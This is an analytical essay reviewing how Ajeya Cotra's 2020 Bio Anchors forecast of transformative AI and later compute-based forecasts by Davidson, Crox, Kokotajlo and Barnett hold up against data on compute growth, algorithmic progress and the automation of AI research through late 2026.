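Whether the figure is plausible depends on how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to produce it. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If algorithms supplied half of the growth in effective compute and training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up ninefold, the square of three. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold because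 each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about twelvefold in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, does not find such numbers credible. He calculates that a company whose researchers were even seven times as fast would rather lose 98 percent of them than give up its AI. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that the newer models make their work about 1.3 times as fast, enough to raise overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. This understates the total speed-up from AI because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. His objection about compute for experiments seems stronger, because Cotra's calculation assumes that this compute stayed on trend.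 If Anthropic gave its faster researchers more compute for experiments, part of the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep adding compute faster than before.

Tadepalli also points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but that event may depend on data from other fields, which METR did not study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people who updated in November should have done so months earlier, based on the companies' own statements.

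All of the group's dates since August assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. The probability that an event will actually happen also depends on whether people deliberately delay development. If there is a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a pause, and a 30 percent chance of a pause that would prevent it, the overall probability is 35 percent.

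## How the 2020 distribution and its updates look in late 2026

We can now check the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected in 2020 against six years of data. Her estimate of the compute needed for TAI is harder to check because nobody has built TAI.

### Why the dates were too late

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, why a report that had been right about so much gave a median date that looked about twenty years too late. His main answer is that Cotra expected effective compute, which combines raw compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate she had expected for the two combined. Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, when she had assumed 1.3-fold.

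On the logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but she didn't account for companies' longer training runs. Growing 10.7-fold a year, developers cover 6.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) in six years, which would have taken eleven years at 3.6-fold.

Cotra had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, and a colleague's summary of an older survey of six fields suggested similar or slightly slower progress. She then lowered the rate further to be cautious.

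A simple calculation shows how much each input matters. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate from GPT-3's roughly 1e23 FLOP in mid-2020, and finds the year it reaches 3e34 FLOP. That figure is the median of Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis and roughly the middle of her whole distribution.

| Assumption | Raw compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Year 3e34 is reached |
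|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expected pace | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2041 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, not lowered | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2037 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3 | 2032 |
| Raw compute and algorithms corrected | 3.6 | 3 | 2031 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms | 3.6 | 6 | 2029 |

Cotra's own median was about 2050 because she expected spending to level off. Correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the delay, as Alexander argues. But the corrected date of about 2031 matches only current forecasts, so it can't confirm the threshold of 3e34 FLOP. No training run has come near that threshold, even after adjusting for algorithmic progress of threefold a year.

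A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suspected that the error came from social pressure, which had more or less settled the date in advance. In the commenter's view, if Cotra had used a higher rate for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. One reply was that she had little freedom because only one suitable study existed in 2020, and that rounding its rate up would still have given a date far too late. The table supports the second point, since using the study's rate unchanged brings the date forward by only four years. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had shortened the forecast in about five ways without simply raising that rate. This suggests she had room to reach a different date in 2020, but it isn't evidence that she had chosen one beforehand.

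One reply under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* agreed that Cotra's timelines were too long, but attributed this mainly to her leaving out how much AI would accelerate its own development before TAI. This omission can't explain most of the error up to 2025, because AI was contributing little to research during that period, but it may matter much more for the remaining progress to TAI.

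Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether progress was as smooth as Cotra assumed. He sees one relevant break, around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, and considers it too small to upset a forecast measured in orders of magnitude. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had expected this kind of change, citing GPT-5, which improved greatly on GPT-4 with probably less than ten times the training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. Cotra's framework can count the new training method as algorithmic progress, but its estimate of the rate of that progress must then account for inventions that nobody could have predicted by extrapolation.

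### The recalculation of Davidson's model

Alexander takes his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Davidson had added the effect of AI on its own development to Cotra's framework. By Alexander's account, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox started from the model's best-guess settings, under which AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040.

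He first raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Alexander's figures, 3.6 and 10.7, are based on different inputs. The 2.5 is the early growth rate in Davidson's interactive model at its original settings, while the 3.6 is Alexander's figure for what both Cotra and Davidson expected. The 12 is a four- to fivefold yearly increase in the compute used to train leading models, multiplied by threefold progress in algorithms. The 10.7 is based on a smaller increase in raw compute, also 3.6-fold, calculated from spending, prices and the length of training runs.

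An increase from 2.5-fold to 12-fold growth a year is an increase from 0.40 to 1.08 OOM a year, so developers would move through a distribution of thresholds 2.7 times as fast. Crox instead describes the change as progress about five times as fast.

In Davidson's model, algorithms improve in response to the researchers and compute devoted to them:

growth in efficiency = (growth in research inputs)^1.25

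Crox kept the exponent and raised the growth of inputs to 2.4-fold a year, which gives 2.4^1.25, or threefold progress.

He also lowered the compute requirement, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He based this on an estimate that the best models of late 2024 had used about 1e27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1 to 100 percent takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting at 2.5 percent leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, and 1e27 × 10^5.3 is 2e32.

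| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Faster growth and lower requirement | Late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows as training becomes more expensive. His central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035, with an average of 2030. Epoch AI's numbers alone give late 2034, although Alexander cites 2030 as the result of putting them into the model. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from a lower compute requirement, which is based on a judgment about what the models of 2024 could do.

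That judgment is uncertain, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was plausible. He relied partly on METR's tests, in which models matched researchers who had about four hours for a machine-learning task. Going from 1 to 10 percent changes the requirement by about one OOM, or roughly a year at 12-fold annual growth. The assumed gap of 6 OOM matters more, since Crox considered gaps from 4.5 to 8 OOM.

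His method does have an advantage over Cotra's. He measures the remaining distance from current models, so an error in estimating past algorithmic progress shifts both the models' effective compute and the requirement by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at 5.3 OOM. Cotra's thresholds are fixed on a 2020 scale, so the error in placing a new model on that scale grows every year.

Almost two years later, the aggressive scenario, in which AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026, has failed. The central scenario is harder to judge. In it, raw compute grows a little over threefold a year at first and algorithms improve slightly less than threefold, so effective compute should have grown roughly 80-fold in two years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 1e26 raw FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 8e27 on the 2022 scale, which is only eight times Crox's estimate for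 2024. Even a run five times as large would make the increase only 40-fold. But in the same scenario AI barely changes the overall pace of research before 2028, and METR has already estimated a doubling at Anthropic. If that estimate is right, AI has had a larger effect than Crox expected with less compute, which suggests faster algorithmic progress, a lower compute requirement or both.

### How far the frontier has moved through the distributions

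Other forecasters used Cotra's scale but put the threshold elsewhere. Kokotajlo wrote in 2023 that his median two years earlier had been 3e29 FLOP. Davidson's best guess was 1e36. Matthew Barnett centred his distribution on 1e32, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, but his estimate assumed 2023 algorithms.

Comparing Barnett's figure directly with the others would make his threshold look too low. With threefold progress a year, 1e32 FLOP in 2023 is equivalent to 2.7e33 FLOP in 2020, which is 27 times as much. Alternatively, one can convert a 2026 run to the 2023 scale by counting three years of progress instead of six.

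The table shows how many OOM a run of 1e26 raw FLOP in late 2026 falls below each median. A negative number means the run exceeds the median.

| Median threshold | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime (1e27) | 0.3 | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Kokotajlo (3e29) | 2.8 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Cotra, short horizon (1e31) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Barnett (1e32, 2023 algorithms) | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
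| Cotra, medium horizon (3e34) | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Davidson (1e36) | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Cotra, evolution (1e41) | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.3 |

If the largest run used 5e26 FLOP, every entry falls by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). The interactive version of Davidson's model labels its 1e36 figure as FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and using that definition would add 0.2 to 1.6 OOM to his row.

What the record shows about Kokotajlo's distribution depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the rate is 1.3-fold, developers have hardly begun to test the distribution. If it is threefold, they are a little over half an OOM short of his median, which fits his forecast well. That forecast used Davidson's model with a threshold of 3e29 and a few other changes, and had AI automating 32 percent of AI research tasks in 2026 and progress becoming explosive in mid-2028. If the rate is sixfold, developers passed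 the median more than a year ago without producing TAI. That would count against him, though he could still be right if developers need time to learn to use the compute.

Barnett's distribution has a stated standard deviation of 3 OOM, so one can calculate the whole update. At threefold progress, a run of 1e26 FLOP is equivalent to 2.7e27 FLOP on his scale, which is 4.57 OOM, or 1.52 standard deviations, below his median. A normal distribution has 6.4 percent of its probability below that point.

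| Algorithmic progress per year | Probability already passed | Median after full truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3% | 1.3e32 |
| 3-fold | 6% | 1.7e32 |
| 6-fold | 11% | 2.6e32 |

Even if we treat the absence of TAI as conclusive, his median rises by less than half an OOM. The choice of rate also matters less than for the 2020 distributions, because the conversion covers only three years.

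Barnett's forecast also shows that a compute distribution doesn't determine a date. A reader noted that a version of Davidson's model with a median of 1e31 gave about a 28 percent chance of full automation before 2030, while Barnett gave TAI a 2 percent chance. One order of magnitude could explain little of that difference. Barnett attributed it mainly to possible regulation, war and other delays, and to slow progress in robotics. He later raised his figure to 18 percent, mostly because the tool he had used to draw the curve made it hard to show his view.

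The choice of anchors had little effect on Cotra's median. Alexander, who argues that the choice hardly mattered, points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that her forecast is nearly the same with only a brain-sized model and a horizon of hours to days. But Cotra gave the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses a quarter of her total weight, and they supplied nearly all of her probability for the amounts of compute that developers have reached. Without them, she would have had almost nothing to update on by 2026, and much lower probabilities of transformative AI in the next few years.

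### Two meanings of "horizon"

Alexander also thinks Cotra's "seconds" anchor has been ruled out. METR has found that models can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived. He adds that if AI needs to handle tasks that take people a few weeks or months before it can improve itself rapidly, as the AI Futures Project guessed, then the anchors of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least a factor of ten.

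This treats METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do, as if it were Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes the data a model learns from. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a brain-sized model could become transformative by learning from data points that are each a few seconds long, given about 1e31 FLOP. She never suggested that a model would be transformative if it could only do tasks that take seconds.

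The two horizons can differ greatly in language models. METR's horizon rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 16,000, while models still learn in pretraining by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about one subjective second.

A model trained mostly on short data points, with well over 1e31 effective FLOP, would count against the short-horizon hypothesis if it still fell short of TAI after developers had worked with it for years. At threefold progress, the largest runs are two orders of magnitude below the hypothesis's median of 1e31. At sixfold progress, they are close to the median, but developers have had little time to work with models at that scale. The absence of TAI therefore makes the hypothesis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

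Long tasks could even be evidence in its favour, if models learned to do them from short ones, but the total growth in compute can't settle this. If the compute requirement had grown in proportion to task length, models would have needed 16,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute has grown about 700,000-fold, which is more than enough.

Alexander's argument is a good one against a different claim, that AI becomes transformative once it can do tasks lasting seconds. His point that people divide most long projects into shorter pieces also makes it less likely that AI must complete a single task lasting years to be transformative. But that point doesn't show how much training AI needs to become good at the pieces.

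Video games offer more direct evidence, because in 2022 Cotra proposed watching for a model that learns an unfamiliar game within a few hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. She compares the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second with perhaps 4e11 FLOP for each word or part of a word that a leading model processes, and concludes that the model seemed to learn the game with considerably less computation than a ten-year-old would.

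*Pokémon* is an old game, though, and models' training data probably includes a great deal about it. Cotra also chose *Slay the Spire 2*, partly because models would have less information to memorise about it. By August, agents in one project had won six of ten runs at the easiest level but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game. A strong human player would do far better after 50 hours. On this evidence, models have not yet passed the test she proposed in 2022, so there is still a case for long training horizons for any form of TAI that must learn new skills quickly.

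### Has AI automated AI research?

Cotra's 2022 revision lowered the bar for TAI to AI that does most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering. If AI companies had built such a system, they would have found the amount of training compute she was trying to estimate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about 75 percent of the coding for inference, the process of running finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day, yet OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

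These figures fall short of the bar. They cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, probably the ones where agents seemed most likely to succeed, and agents still failed more often than they succeeded. The result also implies a 50 percent time horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with the about 40 hours that METR measured on its test tasks.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind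 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred. However, an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and METR's estimate of a doubling concerns only Anthropic.

Cotra now uses a stricter test that she calls parity. A company reaches it when losing all its human technical staff would hurt less than losing its AI agents. In January she forecast a slightly different milestone, at which firing all those staff would slow the company by no more than 25 percent. None of the three companies has reported anything close to this. In March, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her the figure seemed a little high. She kept it because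 she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out automation that fast.

The near miss is still evidence about Cotra's revised thresholds. Her GPT-N hypothesis put the requirement at about 3e29 FLOP for a brain-sized model. If automating AI research took a model with a tenth of the parameters, her 2020 formula would reduce this 63-fold, to about 5e27. If algorithms have improved 1.3-fold a year, a run of 1e26 raw FLOP is still one order of magnitude short of that. At threefold a year, the run exceeds it by 1.2 orders of magnitude, and at sixfold by 3. So unless algorithms have improved very slowly, either the lowest-compute version of her revised forecast was too optimistic, or companies need several more years to make use of the compute they have. At the threefold rate, the original GPT-N figure of 3e29 is still possible.

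### Fixed inputs and false confidence

Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified one reason in 2022, which Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had spread her uncertainty about the compute requirement over more than 20 OOM, but entered the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in the price of compute as "static singular values". Hobbhahn thought this made the whole forecast overconfident. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

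The arithmetic supports him. Over ten years, algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year add 1.1 OOM, and those that improve sixfold a year add 7.8. The difference of 6.6 OOM is nearly as large as the seven OOM between Cotra's short- and long-horizon hypotheses. Cotra had called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and gave it three hypotheses, but she gave algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least, a single value in each version of the model.

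She did let readers change the inputs, and her report included conservative and aggressive versions. The conservative version gave a 2 percent chance of TAI by 2036, the aggressive version 45 percent, and the model's best guess 18 percent. This range shows that the inputs matter, but readers must decide how likely each version is. If she had weighted the conservative and aggressive versions at 25 percent each and the best guess at 50 percent, the average would have been about 21 percent, close to 18 because her scenarios were roughly balanced. Replacing single values with distributions would therefore have helped only if she had also made the distributions wide enough to include threefold progress.

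The blogger nostalgebraist had made a related criticism, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. His main target was the assumption that computer hardware would keep improving, which has held up so far. He mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. He understood the structure of the problem but still picked the wrong input, which suggests varying every input in turn instead of relying on intuition about which one matters.

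### Cotra on her own predictions

Cotra has continued to publish forecasts that can be scored within a year. In December 2024, she registered predictions for the end of 2025. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue. Whether her view of AI looks too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on which measure is used.

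In each of five areas, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave a 20 percent chance.

| Area | 80 percent task, by mid-August | 20 percent task, by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done | Not done |
| Organising events | Unclear (a child's party) | Far from done (a wedding) |
| Making films | Close | Not done |
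| Designing games | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Arguably done |

Her probabilities implied an expected total of four easier tasks and one harder one by December. By August, AI had probably managed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence says the milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Multiple systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. For the harder mathematics task, it was unclear whether an AI could also explain its result well enough to write the paper.

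She did not automatically raise her probability of much larger changes. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic. Organising a wedding requires months of reliable judgment, which AI was nowhere near providing. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern, with agents doing well at monitoring a process and badly at some of the engineering.

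Her longer-term forecast has also moved since 2022. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts in the early 2030s at everything they can do remotely by computer. This is a higher bar than automating AI research, for which her 2022 median was about 2040. She still expected slower progress than many others did. At a panel in New York, seven or eight of about ten participants had predicted that by 2030 AI could do everything people can do, and she was not among them.

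None of this yet shows whether her 2022 forecast was better than her 2020 one. The 2022 forecast gave TAI a 35 percent chance of arriving by 2036, up from 15 percent in the 2020 forecast. If TAI arrives by then, that will favour the 2022 forecast by a likelihood ratio of 2.3 (0.35/0.15). If it doesn't, that will favour the 2020 forecast by a ratio of 1.3 (0.85/0.65). The fact that TAI hasn't arrived yet very slightly favours the 2020 forecast, because the 2022 forecast gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2026, while the 2020 forecast didn't reach 10 percent until 2032.
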